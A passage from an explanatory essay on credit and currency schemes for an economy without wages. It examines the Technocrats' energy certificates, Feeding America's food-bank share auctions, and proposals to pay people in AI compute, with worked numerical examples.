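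The argument also has a gap, because workers can buy as much as before if their hours halve and their hourly pay doubles. The Technocrats themselves accepted that industry could shorten the working day instead of dismissing people. Wages stop distributing goods only when employers no longer need people at any wage they could live on. That had not happened in 1933, but AI might make it happen, so the plan suits the economy the Technocrats predicted better than their own.

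### How the certificates would work

A single organisation would own and run all industry from Panama to the North Pole. Every two years its governing body, the Continental Control, would decide how much energy the continent could use. It would first set aside energy for new factories, roads, schools, hospitals, local transport and the care of children. Every man and woman over 25 would receive an equal share of the rest as income for life. An income of 100,000 kilocalories a day, for example, would be about 116 kilowatt-hours (kWh), enough to drive a Ford of the time some 50 miles.

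The price of each good would be the energy used to make it. If a factory and its suppliers used 50,000 kWh in a month to make 10,000 pairs of shoes, a pair would cost 5 kWh. *The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938) describes a specimen certificate on which a man with 13,090 units buys size 11 shoes for 23 units, which leaves him 13,067.

A certificate resembled a blank cheque with the owner's identity printed on it. It had no value until the owner signed it over for a purchase, and nobody else could use it. The shop could not spend it again. The distribution office punched it with the item and the energy used to produce it, cancelled it and sent the data to headquarters.

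Unspent income would lapse at the end of the two-year period. The Technocrats chose two years because the continent's longest production cycle, which included Cuban sugar cane, took a little over one year (Fezer's pamphlet gives 14 or 15 months). They feared that people who saved up claims would later spend them all at once and upset the production plan. They also thought nobody with a guaranteed lifetime income needed savings. If the Control allowed for four billion tons of coal and people used only three, the last billion would stay in the ground.

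People would still work, from the age of 25 to 45. Time's *Science* put the working week at about 12½ hours, and The Spectator's *Technocracy* (1933) reported four days of four hours each. But people's income would not depend on their hours or their job.

### Which parts of money they removed

The certificates served as a unit of account, since every price and budget was in energy. Holders could choose which goods to claim with them, so one person could take more shoes and another more train journeys. They were not a medium of exchange, because nobody who accepted one could spend it again, and they were a store of value only until the period ended. They were credits, much like the named vouchers Kerve proposed in Russia, except that Kerve's workers had to earn theirs.

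The Technocrats designed energy certificates that people could not save or transfer, to avoid the problems they saw in ordinary money. They imagined a government that produced 200 billion dollars' worth of goods in a year and gave people 200 billion dollars to buy them. Prices might rise before people had spent the money. Some people would save, so some goods would go unsold and production would fall. Others would be good at getting money out of their neighbours, and the most successful could eventually bribe officials and buy control of the system.

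A writer for Mises Wire objects that expiry forces everyone to spend and takes away the choice to save. Expiry did not force anyone to spend, since the Technocrats expected people to leave part of their income unspent and attached no penalty to doing so. But the writer is right that the plan prevented saving. A woman could not live modestly for six years to save up for a year of sailing, nor could she lend her unused income to a neighbour whose house had burned down.

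The certificates would have recorded only what people consumed, not the contributions that money records under the record-keeping theory. This is one answer to what money would record if machines did the work, but it would be intrusive. Headquarters would have tabulated purchases by item, region, occupation, age and sex, and Fezer noted that officials could trace a person's movements across the continent from their purchases.

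### Two bottles of wine

Pricing goods by the energy used to make them works badly when something other than energy is scarce. Suppose a district of 1,000 adults can buy two wines, and each takes 5 kWh a bottle to produce and deliver. One comes from a plain that can supply as much as people want, and the other from a single slope that yields 100 bottles a year. Both must cost 5 kWh. At that price 400 people want a bottle from the slope, so 300 of them go without, and the bottles go to those who queue first or know the shopkeeper.

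The shop could raise the price instead. If ten buyers drop out for every extra kilowatt-hour, a price of 35 kWh leaves 100 buyers and no queue. But the bottle took only 5 kWh to make. The other 30 kWh reflect how much people want wine from that slope, which the Technocrats called "value" and wanted to abolish. The buyers would also hand in 3,000 kWh more than the wine had used, which the Control could give back as an extra 3 kWh for each adult. Such a system could work quite well, with equal incomes and no wages, but its prices would no longer measure energy.

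If the Control kept the price at 5 kWh, people would probably trade anyway, because they could resell the wine even though they could not sell their certificates. Someone who never drank wine would have a reason to queue for a bottle and swap it for something else, and before long some convenient good might circulate as money, as cigarettes did in Radford's camp. The shopkeeper could also sell bottles under the counter, so the certificates would not have ended bribery.

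The Technocrats' answer was abundance. Fezer pointed out that air has no price because there is plenty of it, and thought the same could be true of anything people need. This answer works fairly well for shoes, because factories could see from the cancelled certificates which sizes were running out and make more of them. It doesn't help with the slope, because more energy would not make it any larger. Fezer wrote that the certificates were "not applicable to any society operating under scarcity conditions", a concession that probably weakens the plan more than he realised.

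Energy pricing would make a particular barber's or teacher's time almost free, however many people wanted it. Fezer left human effort out of the accounts because it came to less than 2 percent of all the energy used. Time reported that the Energy Survey equated eight hours of a man's time with 1.5 million foot-pounds, or a little over half a kilowatt-hour. If the Control had counted labour at that rate, half an hour with a barber would have cost about 0.035 kWh, apart from the lighting and hot water, and one day's income would have bought more than 3,000 haircuts.

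Energy content would be the right price only if energy were the only scarce resource. Factories could then make more of any good, using the same energy per unit, until there was no queue for it. Strumilin's labour unit likewise required labour to be the only scarce resource.

### Objections and decline

Socialists were among the critics. Hardcastle (1933) wrote in *Technocracy*, an article in a British socialist paper, that the craze rested on a distortion of the facts. The American socialist Temple (1944) objected that Technocrats would treat people as a chemist treats microbes. Scott's followers gave some grounds for this charge in their textbook, where they dismissed democracy and human equality as useless for designing a government. Under their plan, the hundred or so members of the Continental Control would choose their own director, and officials would appoint people to lower posts.

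Temple's objection applies to the certificates as well as the constitution. If one organisation issues everybody's income, cancels it and owns every shop, a citizen who quarrels with that organisation has no savings to fall back on, and her friends cannot transfer any income to her. Fezer promised that nobody's purchasing power would ever be cut, but under the plan nobody outside the Control could have enforced the promise.

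The public lost interest for simpler reasons. In the five weeks after Christmas 1932, the New York Times printed 18 articles in favour of Technocracy and 38 against it, according to a count that Adair reproduces. On 13 January 1933 Scott spoke to a banquet of bankers and industrialists in New York, and radio stations across the country carried the speech. He struggled for words and told his listeners that "Technocracy has no theory of the assumption of power". Within days the president of Columbia denied any academic connection with the group, and later that month four of Scott's main colleagues resigned.

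Scott continued with a new organisation, Technocracy Inc., whose membership was largest around 1938 to 1940, well after newspaper coverage had faded. It predicted that the price system would collapse by 1937, and later that it would collapse before 1940. Neither prediction came true, and Adair found no visible effect of the movement on politics. No country ever issued the certificates, so the arguments for and against them have not been tested in practice.

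### Energy as the "true currency"

Elon Musk's maternal grandfather, Joshua Haldeman, led the Technocracy movement's branch in Regina, Canada. Musk has called energy the "true currency", which could mean several things, each of which would require different conditions to be true.

It may mean only that energy will limit what an AI economy can make. Prices or rationing would then have to determine who gets energy, but nobody would have to pay with it. Water is the scarcest resource in many desert towns, and people there buy it with ordinary money.

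Energy could also become the unit of account. Shops would then quote prices in kilowatt-hours and, unlike the Technocrats, could set them to balance supply and demand. Somebody would first have to define the unit, because a kilowatt-hour at noon in June is a different good from one on a January evening, and on some grids the price falls below zero at sunny hours. Lenders would also need the price of electricity to stay steady relative to other prices. Suppose a haircut costs 30 dollars and electricity costs 15 cents per kWh, so the haircut costs 200 kWh. If new solar plants cut the price of electricity to 3 cents, the same haircut costs 1,000 kWh. Someone who lent 1,000 kWh when that bought five haircuts would get back enough for one. The unit would lose value fastest in the future Musk predicts, where energy becomes very cheap.

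Electricity could instead back a currency if an issuer promised to deliver a set amount of it for each note. In 1921 the carmaker Henry Ford proposed money of this kind, backed by the hydroelectric dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, where Scott had worked on a building site a few years earlier. The issuer would need power stations, a grid that reached the noteholders, and a rule about when they could claim their electricity. An issuer with enough gold in its vault can redeem all its notes at once, but electricity is expensive to store. If a company with a 100-megawatt plant issued a million notes for 100 kWh each, it would have to run the plant at full capacity for six weeks to redeem them all, so the notes would be more like bonds than gold-backed banknotes.

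Bitcoin does not meet these conditions, although Musk has linked it to energy. The computers that create bitcoins use a great deal of electricity, but nobody has promised to supply electricity in exchange for a coin. The cost of that electricity limits who can produce coins, and a coin's value still depends on other people accepting it.

The Technocrats would have rejected notes backed by electricity because the notes would circulate and people could save them for as long as the issuer kept its promise. Such notes would also give no income to people without wages. The Continental Control could hand out equal claims because it would own every power station on the continent. Where private companies own the power stations, they would issue the notes, and people with no work to sell could get them only by selling something else or receiving a transfer.

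## Food-bank shares: credits issued according to need

Since 2005 the American charity Feeding America has run a currency that resembles the Technocrats' energy certificates in some ways. The charity supplies about 200 regional food banks, warehouses that pass food on to local pantries and soup kitchens. The food banks bid for truckloads of donated food with "shares", which Feeding America issues according to how many poor people live in each food bank's area. As with the certificates, holders do almost nothing to earn their shares and can't spend them outside the system. But the food banks' bids set the prices, and spent shares go back into circulation.

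### The queue before 2005

The University of Chicago economist Canice Prendergast, who sat on the committee that designed the shares, describes the queue they replaced in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017). Feeding America ranked food banks by how much food they had received relative to need. When a manufacturer or shop chain had a truckload to give away, Feeding America called the food bank at the top of the list, which had four to six hours to accept or refuse. A food bank that refused still lost its place, because donors wanted their warehouses cleared and Feeding America wanted to keep its donors.

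The queue worked by its own standard, since a food bank with 1 percent more need received 1.01 percent more pounds of food. But a pound of potato chips counted the same as a pound of chicken. Feeding America also supplied only about a quarter of the food banks' food and knew little about the rest, so it offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank when its warehouse was already full of them. Sutton's *How to actually feed America* describes a truckload of pickles in five-gallon buckets offered to the Food Bank of Alaska, whose director could pay 5,000 dollars to ship them across the Gulf of Alaska or go to the back of the queue.

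Selling the food for dollars would have shown what each food bank wanted, but those best at raising money would have got the best food. The committee therefore gave each food bank a budget of shares based on its need and let bidding set the prices. Several food bank directors distrusted markets. One of them, John Arnold from western Michigan, told Prendergast, "I am a socialist. That's why I run a food bank," but later became one of the keenest bidders.

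### How the shares work

Each food bank's budget depends on its "goal factor", a measure of need. According to *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (Prendergast, 2015), Feeding America counts each resident below the poverty line as 0.73, each resident between the line and 185 percent of it as 0.22, and everyone else as 0.05, based on how much each group uses food pantries. It then divides the food bank's total by the national total.

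Feeding America auctions truckloads twice every weekday, posting them online at least two hours beforehand. Food banks submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays its bid in shares. At midnight, Feeding America redistributes the shares spent that day in proportion to need. Food banks can't exchange shares for dollars. They can save them indefinitely, without interest, but a food bank that has accumulated 200,000 shares receives no more.

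If nobody wants a load, food banks can bid as low as minus 2,000 shares, and the winner receives shares for taking it. Smaller food banks can borrow shares without interest and repay them with at least half of the shares they receive each night.

Suppose the system had only three food banks, City, Valley and Coast, with 50, 30 and 20 percent of the need. City has generous local donors and wants only cereal, while Valley and Coast are short of most things. One day Feeding America offers four loads.

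| Load | City bids | Valley bids | Coast bids | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal | 6,000 | 2,500 | 4,000 | City pays 6,000 |
| Tinned beans | none | 900 | 700 | Valley pays 900 |
| Potatoes | none | 200 | none | Valley pays 200 |
| Soda | none | −800 | −500 | Coast receives 500 |

The food banks have spent 7,100 shares and received 500, so Feeding America has 6,600 to hand out at midnight.

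| | City | Valley | Coast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance in the morning | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| After the auctions | 4,000 | 4,900 | 4,500 | 13,400 |
| Handed out at midnight | 3,300 | 1,980 | 1,320 | 6,600 |
| Balance the next morning | 7,300 | 6,880 | 5,820 | 20,000 |

City won the cereal with a bid of 6,000 shares. That night 1,800 of those shares went to Valley, 1,200 to Coast and 3,000 back to City, which got half its bid back only because it makes up half of this tiny system. Among 200 food banks, the average one gets back half a percent. Prendergast remembers that a director on the committee was delighted to realise that if Los Angeles bid a huge number of shares for frozen chicken, everyone else would get them.

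Coast could also have borrowed 2,500 shares and bid 6,500 for the cereal. With 1,320 shares coming in each night, it could have repaid the loan within four nights.

Coast's 500 shares for the soda are the nearest thing to a wage in this system, because Coast earned them by taking something nobody else wanted. Food banks can also earn shares by auctioning food they already have. They sold about 12 million pounds a year this way, though Feeding America originally took 10 percent of the proceeds because it assumed that a food bank with food to sell probably had enough. In terms of the record-keeping theory, then, most shares record a food bank's need, and a few record its contributions.

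### A money supply tied to pounds of food

The committee wanted past prices to be a good guide to what to bid, because a small food bank that buys bread twice a year can't follow the market as closely as a large one can. So Feeding America changes the total number of shares each year in proportion to the pounds of food it has to allocate.

Feeding America holds the ratio of shares to pounds of food fixed, but its prices still moved a lot. The average price of a pound of food was 0.13 shares in 2006, 0.24 in 2008 and 0.17 in 2012, then fell to 0.07 in 2013 and 0.06 in 2014. Musk told The Economist that inflation is simply the ratio of money to goods, which would not explain these changes if goods are measured in pounds.

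If the number of shares per pound is constant, the average price per pound can change only when food banks spend their shares faster or slower. Between 2006 and 2008 the pounds of food on the system rose 9 percent, while the shares spent on it rose from 42 million to 87 million. If Feeding America followed its rule, food banks must have been spending their shares almost twice as fast. Prendergast says many were slow to spend at first because they were still learning the system. He suspects that a change in the mix of food caused the later fall but had not checked this. A worse mix would fit, since food banks might then have saved their shares for better food.

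The committee had expected a pound of average food to cost about one share and was wrong by a factor of six. This did no harm, because food banks soon learned what a share would buy. Swings in velocity are a bigger problem for anyone trying to stabilise prices by matching money to output. These swings would probably be larger in an economy where people could hold other assets and machines kept producing new goods that nobody could measure by the pound.

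### Results from 64,570 auctions

In the 64,570 auctions that Prendergast analysed, held between July 2005 and the end of 2011, a pound of cereal sold for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks already received so much produce from other donors that another truckload was worth almost nothing to them, or less than nothing if their fridges were full. Feeding America could hardly have guessed the 49-to-1 ratio; Sutton reports that the economists had expected about 6 to 1.

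He then compared "food-rich" food banks, which bought more than the average amount of expensive food, with "food-poor" ones, which bought less. Under the queue, an average food bank would have received 1.91 million pounds of cheap food and 573,000 pounds of expensive food a year. At auction, a pound of expensive food cost as much as nearly seven pounds of cheap food. A food-rich bank that spent all its shares would have given up 760,000 pounds of cheap food for another 112,000 pounds of expensive food.

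Food-rich food banks left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for the others. Food-poor ones got 66 percent more cheap food and 10 percent more expensive food than under the queue. The Technocrats had feared that goods would go unsold if people saved their income. That danger is real when prices are fixed, as theirs were. Here prices could fall, so when one food bank saved its shares, others could buy the food for less.

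The food-rich food banks got less of both kinds, but they could presumably manage best without it. Prendergast can't confirm this directly, because he sorted food banks by what they bought and had no data on their warehouse stocks.

A food bank's need now determines its budget of shares but not how much food it gets. According to *How market design can feed the poor* in Works in Progress, a food bank with 10 percent more measured need received only 4.3 percent more food by weight under the new system, because some food banks bought better food or saved their shares.

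The supply of food rose by more than 50 million pounds in the first year. In an earlier draft, Prendergast dates the same rise to the first seven months, when supply went from the usual 140 million pounds or so to 192 million. About 12 million pounds of the increase was food that food banks sold to each other, which is plainly a result of the new system. The cause of the rest is less certain. Donors may have given more because 200 food banks could now bid for a load at once and somebody would collect it quickly. But Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans two months after the auctions began and may have made companies more generous that autumn.

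Prendergast's later paper, *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), estimated that the new allocation raised the value of the food by 21 percent, or 115 million dollars a year. Food banks saved another 16 million dollars a year by choosing food closer to them. Small food banks got 72 percent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutrition.

Prendergast helped to design the system, so an independent estimate is useful. In *Choice by Design*, Altmann used bids from 26,617 auctions between 2014 and 2017 to estimate what each food bank wanted, then simulated how each would have done under the old queue. He found that switching to auctions benefited food banks as much as 32.7 percent more food would have, or 27 percent without giving extra weight to needier food banks. On average, 88 percent of food banks were better off. Most of the others had done well under the queue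 by accepting food that the rest turned down.

Altmann also simulated systems between the two. He attributes 16 percent of the gain to offering each load to every food bank instead of about ten, and 36 percent to letting food banks bid. He attributes the remaining 48 percent to auctioning a day's loads together, so that food banks know what else is available before they choose. Some of that 48 percent might be possible without a currency, but Altmann could not tell how much because he was unable to simulate a system that offered loads in batches without bids.

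One of his simulations is relevant to proposals to give people goods instead of money. In it, food banks received random loads in proportion to need and could refuse them only if their stocks were extremely high. They were worse off than if Feeding America had given them nothing, because storing and moving the unwanted food cost more than the rest of the food was worth.

### The system in 2025 and 2026

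The auctions still run, but they handle less food than before. In 2021 they moved 136 million pounds of food and 12 million pounds of other goods, according to Feeding America's *The CHOICE System* (2024), compared with 291 million pounds in 2012. Around 2015 Feeding America took fresh produce out of the auctions because it spoiled while food banks bid for it. Feeding America originally planned to give the produce to whichever food bank could collect it fastest. Produce was about 30 percent of the food, so its removal would explain more than half of the fall.

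Feeding America is also considering replacing the auctions with posted prices, Sutton reported in November 2025. After twenty years, prices are predictable enough that food banks could buy from a list. She points out that in an emergency, large, well-staffed food banks could buy the listed food before others get to it. According to Feeding America's *MealConnect FY25 Impact Report*, manufacturers' donations will eventually move from the auction system to MealConnect, the charity's main platform for sourcing food. It is unclear whether food banks will bid for them there with shares.

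An emergency of this kind came in the autumn of 2025, when a government shutdown interrupted federal food programmes. KBIA's *How Feeding America uses auctions to distribute donations to food banks* (2025) follows Daryle Bascom, who bids on behalf of a food bank in Columbia, Missouri. He won a truckload of snacks for 3,000 shares. He wanted baby formula more, but it went to New York for 40,000 shares, more than he had in his account. The average winning bid in Altmann's data was about 2,100 shares.

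Other sources of food are also shrinking. The US Department of Agriculture cancelled a billion dollars of funding for two food-bank programmes in March 2025 (Caspi, Costa da Silva and Gombi Vaca, *Protecting Nutrition in the Charitable Food System*, 2026). Feeding America says food banks already received 30 percent less food from the larger programme and expected a further 25 percent fall in fiscal 2026. Little of this food went through the auctions, but food banks that lose it will bid more shares for the food that does. The rule for issuing shares won't prevent the resulting price rise, and shouldn't, because the higher prices reflect a real shortage.

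### Could households live on shares?

Prendergast raised the idea of giving food pantries cards loaded with a similar currency, but he did not propose it for households. He thinks shares worked for two main reasons. Over a million pounds of food arrive every day, so a food bank that loses a bid today can expect something similar soon. Food banks also have no known end date, so they don't mind saving their shares.

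Households could usually meet the first condition for groceries. A family can wait a week for cheaper cereal, but a baby can't wait for formula, as in the New York example. Food banks can be patient partly because three quarters of their food comes from elsewhere, whereas a household living entirely on credits would have no other source. Beach plots and city-centre flats rarely become available, so people would have to save for years and trust the issuer for just as long.

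Course bidding at universities shows what happens without the second condition. Many business schools give students a fixed budget of points to bid for popular courses. The school can then see how much each student wants a course, which it could not learn from a sign-up list. But points are worth nothing after graduation, so a student in her last term should bid everything she has left, even for a course she only mildly wants, and may outbid a first-year student who wants it badly. Prendergast notes that these systems have problems of their own. A student needs a whole timetable, so the value of a course to her depends on which others she gets. If she bids for each course separately and wins two that meet at the same hour, she has wasted the points she spent on one of them. Households would have the same problem, since a cheap flat is not much use without a way to get to it.

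Households would also be more tempted than food banks to trade on the side. Food banks have always shared food informally, and Altmann thinks they are very unlikely to rig the auctions because most of their managers want to help others. People buying for themselves have less reason to hold back. A couple with no children could bid for baby formula and sell it to desperate parents, much as Radford's prisoners bought bread to resell. Theft would also be a problem. A food bank has little use for stolen shares, since Feeding America knows which truck collected each load. But formula from a shop is easy to resell, and American thieves already copy food-benefit cards and empty the accounts.

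Measuring need would be harder still. Altmann estimates that an extra share was worth four times as much to some food banks as to others, and that this had very little to do with their goal factors. The formula counts poor residents but not local donations, such as food from a nearby cannery. This omission did limited damage because food banks with plenty of food left shares unspent. For households, the formula would have to allow for illness, disability, large families and cold houses. Feeding America set up a committee of food bank directors to hear appeals, but by 2017 no food bank had made one. If one American household in a thousand appealed, there would be about 130,000 cases.

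Whoever issues the credits can also change the formula, as Feeding America did in the reform that introduced shares. Previously, it had given equal weight to an area's share of the population and its share of poor people. Suppose the country consisted of two areas with a million people each. The first has 200,000 people below the poverty line and 200,000 just above it, while the second has 50,000 and 100,000. The old formula would give the second area 35 percent of the budget and the new one 31.5 percent, so its food bank would lose a tenth of its budget although nobody there had become richer.

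Food banks had some protection because they voted on the reform and passed it by a large majority, but poor households have less. The nearest thing they have to shares is SNAP, a federal programme that puts money for food on a card and provides about nine meals for every one from a food bank. SNAP payments stopped during the 2025 government shutdown. From October 2027 some states may have to pay up to 15 percent of the cost of benefits, according to Feeding America's *Federal Nutrition Programs*, and states that can't afford it might restrict benefits. In an economy without wages, people could not make up for such a cut by working more.

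### Credits that buy only one kind of thing

Even if the issuer were perfectly fair, shares would only allocate food that already exists. When the price of cereal rises, the cereal company receives no shares, and it could not pay its suppliers with them if it did. It donates what it has made by mistake or failed to sell. Prendergast hoped that the prices would help Feeding America decide which donors to approach, but most decisions about what to produce are made in the dollar economy. A society that used credits for everything would have to own the farms and factories, as the Technocrats intended, or pay their owners in something the owners could spend.

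Food banks also need dollars for trucks, fuel, refrigeration and staff. Shares have no official exchange rate with dollars, so a food bank can't use shares to decide whether to spend more on transport and less on refrigeration.

An issuer could give households separate credits for food, travel and housing. Suppose two families each receive 500 food credits and 500 travel credits. One has three teenage sons and never leaves town, and the other has a daughter living abroad. Both would gain if the first family swapped 200 travel credits for 200 of the second family's food credits. If the issuer allows such swaps, the credits will have an exchange rate and soon work much like a single currency. If it forbids them, the families will probably trade food for train tickets instead.

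## Compute as income and as a unit of price

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has suggested giving people credits for compute, the computing capacity on which AI systems run. People could sell these credits from the start, whereas food banks can't sell their shares for dollars. CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures exchanges, has begun to call compute a currency. Altman's idea is about what people without wages would live on, while CME's slogan is about what they would pay with. Compute could be a good source of income but work poorly as money, just as a rented-out flat does.

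### Altman's change of mind

Altman took up basic income in 2016 and funded a study that gave 1,000 Americans on low incomes 1,000 dollars a month for three years. Weeks reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that the recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week and spent more on health care and education. They also felt better at first, but the improvement had faded by the second year.

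In May 2024, in the All-In podcast's *In conversation with Sam Altman*, Altman suggested that the future might look more like "universal basic compute" than universal basic income. Instead of dollars, everybody would get a "productivity slice", a share of the compute of GPT-7, a model three generations ahead of the one OpenAI then sold. They could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. In the same answer he made a good case for dollars, saying that poor people who got money would make good decisions and the market would do the rest.

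Sam Altman put a number on the idea in a July 2025 interview with the comedian Theo Von. *Sam Altman’s Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025) summarises it as a plan to divide part of the world's AI capacity equally among everyone on Earth, who could use, sell or pool their shares. "Everybody gets one trillion tokens," Altman said, as quoted in Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*. A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than an English word, and AI companies charge by the token.

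He can't have meant the number very seriously. If a million tokens cost one dollar, a trillion would cost a million dollars, and giving that many to each of eight billion people would cost about seventy times what the world produces in a year. At a cent per million tokens, each person's share would be worth 10,000 dollars, and the total would still be about 70 percent of annual world output.

In the spring of 2026 Altman said, "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did." He thought a fixed cash payment would not be enough, and he now favoured collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else" (both remarks are in Weeks's article). The year before, he had explained to Von that he wanted an ownership share that would "compound and get more valuable over time", so that people would feel they were taking part. This is a better argument for equities than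 for tokens, because companies that sell tokens keep cutting the price.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would buy long-term assets across the economy, including AI companies, and could pay the returns directly to citizens (quoted in Gardels, *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*). OpenAI also proposed shifting taxes from pay towards company profits and capital gains, because AI could shrink the payroll taxes that support Social Security (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*).

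OpenAI left it to governments and AI companies to decide how to fill the fund. Altman had proposed one method in *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay he discussed at GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Companies above a certain size would give the fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value each year. A trillion-dollar company would give $25 billion in shares in the first year. If the fund never sold any, it would own about 22 percent of the company after ten years.

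The fund would cover only American citizens, while the 2025 idea would give everyone a trillion tokens. A Kenyan translator who lost her work to American AI would get the tokens but nothing from the fund.

Critics distrusted the source more than the ideas. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, told Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, that OpenAI had the most at stake in the conversation, though she thought people should still take the document seriously. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called it "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". The suspicion seems more justified for universal basic compute than for the fund, because a government that gave every citizen compute would have to buy it from a seller such as OpenAI.

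### Restrepo's model of wages and compute

Some proposals would give everyone an allowance of compute, but nobody proposes this for other inputs such as steel. The best argument that compute is different comes from the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who also advises the AI company Anthropic. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), he studies what happens to output and wages in the long run if computers can do every kind of work and the amount of compute keeps growing.

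For each kind of work, the model specifies how much compute is needed to replace an hour of a person's labour. Restrepo assumes that this amount is finite for all work, including therapy and nursing, though it may be enormous. He separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand if the economy is to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, and live music is probably supplementary.

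The number of people is fixed, so if only people produced energy, growth would eventually stall. A growing economy therefore ends up using compute for every bottleneck. From then on, a person who does an hour of such work frees the compute that would otherwise have done it, and her hour is worth exactly that much. If all work is a bottleneck, output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute that would replace everybody's work, and A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. A is also the price of compute, measured in goods. The hourly wage of a person with skill s is

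W(s) = A × CEU(s)

Compute-equivalent units (CEU) measure the compute needed to replace an hour of the most demanding work a person can do. People doing supplementary work that no machine has taken over earn less than that compute is worth, because at a higher wage somebody would automate their job.

Suppose one chip-hour, the use of one AI chip for an hour, produces 3 dollars' worth of goods, and replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes one chip-hour. The bookkeeper earns 3 dollars an hour, because if she asked for 4, her employer would rent the chip instead. If replacing an hour of a roofer's work takes 20 chip-hours, including the cost of running the robot, he earns 60 dollars an hour.

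An economy with 1,000 such bookkeepers and 9,000 chips produces 3 × 10,000 = 30,000 dollars an hour, and the bookkeepers get a tenth of it. With 99,000 chips, it produces 300,000 dollars an hour. The bookkeepers still earn 3 dollars an hour each, but their combined share falls to 1 percent. In the model, long-run output grows as fast as compute, and nearly all the income goes to the owners of compute.

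If the bookkeepers together owned a tenth of the 99,000 chips, each would receive another 29.70 dollars an hour, ten times her wage, and this income would keep rising with the number of chips. Restrepo suggests either taxing the gains to pay a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns. Neither is better in his model, because a 10 percent tax on income from compute would raise as much as owning a tenth of the chips.

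The formula allows for high wages. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs very roughly 10^15. If replacing a worker took as much computing as her whole brain does, it would require 10 to 1,000 chips, and at 3 dollars a chip-hour she could earn 30 to 3,000 dollars an hour. AI systems already do a lot of office work with much less computing than that, so the limit on wages for office work is lower.

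### Would compute be a steady measure of value?

In the same model, compute would also make a fairly good unit of account. Each good that machines produce costs the compute needed to produce it, and a unit of compute always buys the same quantity of goods because A settles at a constant. The Technocrats wanted energy to work this way. As in their scheme, a good's price equals its compute content only if nothing else is scarce. A flat in central Stockholm would cost far more compute than it took to build, because land there is scarce too. Restrepo says his argument that workers gain as a group can also fail once the economy depends on other finite resources, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

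Even without land, A is constant only once the transition is complete. Restrepo describes two paths to that point. If the software is ready but compute is scarce, A falls steadily as companies add chips. If chips are plentiful but the software isn't ready, A can jump whenever a new system can do something valuable that earlier systems couldn't, because every chip then has a better use.

A also rises if AI does scientific research. In that version of the model, output grows (1 + 1/β) times as fast as compute, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 30 percent a year and β is 3, output grows by 40 percent a year and each unit of compute buys 10 percent more goods each year. To repay a ten-year loan of 1,000 units of compute, a borrower would have to give up two and a half times as many goods as the compute could buy when they borrowed it.

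The model also assumes that the compute needed for each task has stopped falling. At present it is still falling.

### A chip-hour, a token and a share of capacity

Altman has used "compute" to mean several things. A slice of GPT-7's compute might mean hours on the chips that run it, a number of tokens it generates, or a percentage of the total capacity of OpenAI's data centres. People who each received a different one of these would soon have very different incomes.

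Answers of a given quality get cheaper as software improves. Altman told the All-In podcast that making a model twice as efficient at the same quality is like having twice as much compute. Suppose that such gains and better chips together cut the cost of a given level of performance 13-fold a year. A claim on tokens from a model of fixed ability then loses about 92 percent (1 − 1/13) of its money value in a year.

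The rent of a chip need not keep falling. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reports that an index of H100 rents by the data company Silicon Data fell 23 percent, from 3.06 dollars an hour in September 2024 to 2.36 in June 2025. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40 percent, and attributed this to soaring demand for Anthropic's coding system, for freely available models, and from AI companies that had just raised money. The two series measure different contracts, so they can't be combined. Still, a four-year-old chip became more expensive to rent, which fits Restrepo's case where better software makes each chip more valuable.

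The rent of a chip and the price of the work it does can change at different rates, because software changes how much a chip can do. Suppose a chip rents for 3 dollars an hour and answers 300 science questions in that time, at a cent each. A year later, a smaller and better model answers 3,900 questions an hour on the same chip. If the rent is still 3 dollars, an answer costs less than a tenth of a cent. (In practice, newer chips would account for part of the fall.) Better software can also lower the most the bookkeeper can earn. If replacing an hour of her work used to take one chip-hour and now takes a thirteenth of one, her limit falls from 3 dollars an hour to 23 cents, unless chip rents rise.

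The table follows three claims, each worth 1,000 dollars at the start. It assumes that a chip-hour always rents for 3 dollars, that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, and that the world's total capacity doubles every year.

| Yearly claim | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 333 chip-hours | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
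| Tokens of fixed quality | $1,000 | $77 | $6 | $0.46 |
| Fixed percentage of all capacity | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |

The assumption of flat rent is generous. If rents halved each time capacity doubled, the fixed number of chip-hours would be worth 125 dollars after three years, while the percentage of capacity would still be worth 1,000 dollars.

The fall in the value of tokens would not hurt people who use their tokens themselves. Someone who uses them for help with a tax return would get the same help next year. The fall would hurt people who sell their tokens to buy food, though less if AI had also made food cheaper. A household living on its allotment would have to sell most of it, and an income that shrank by nine tenths every year could not replace a wage, however generous it was at first.

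### Paying the rent with compute

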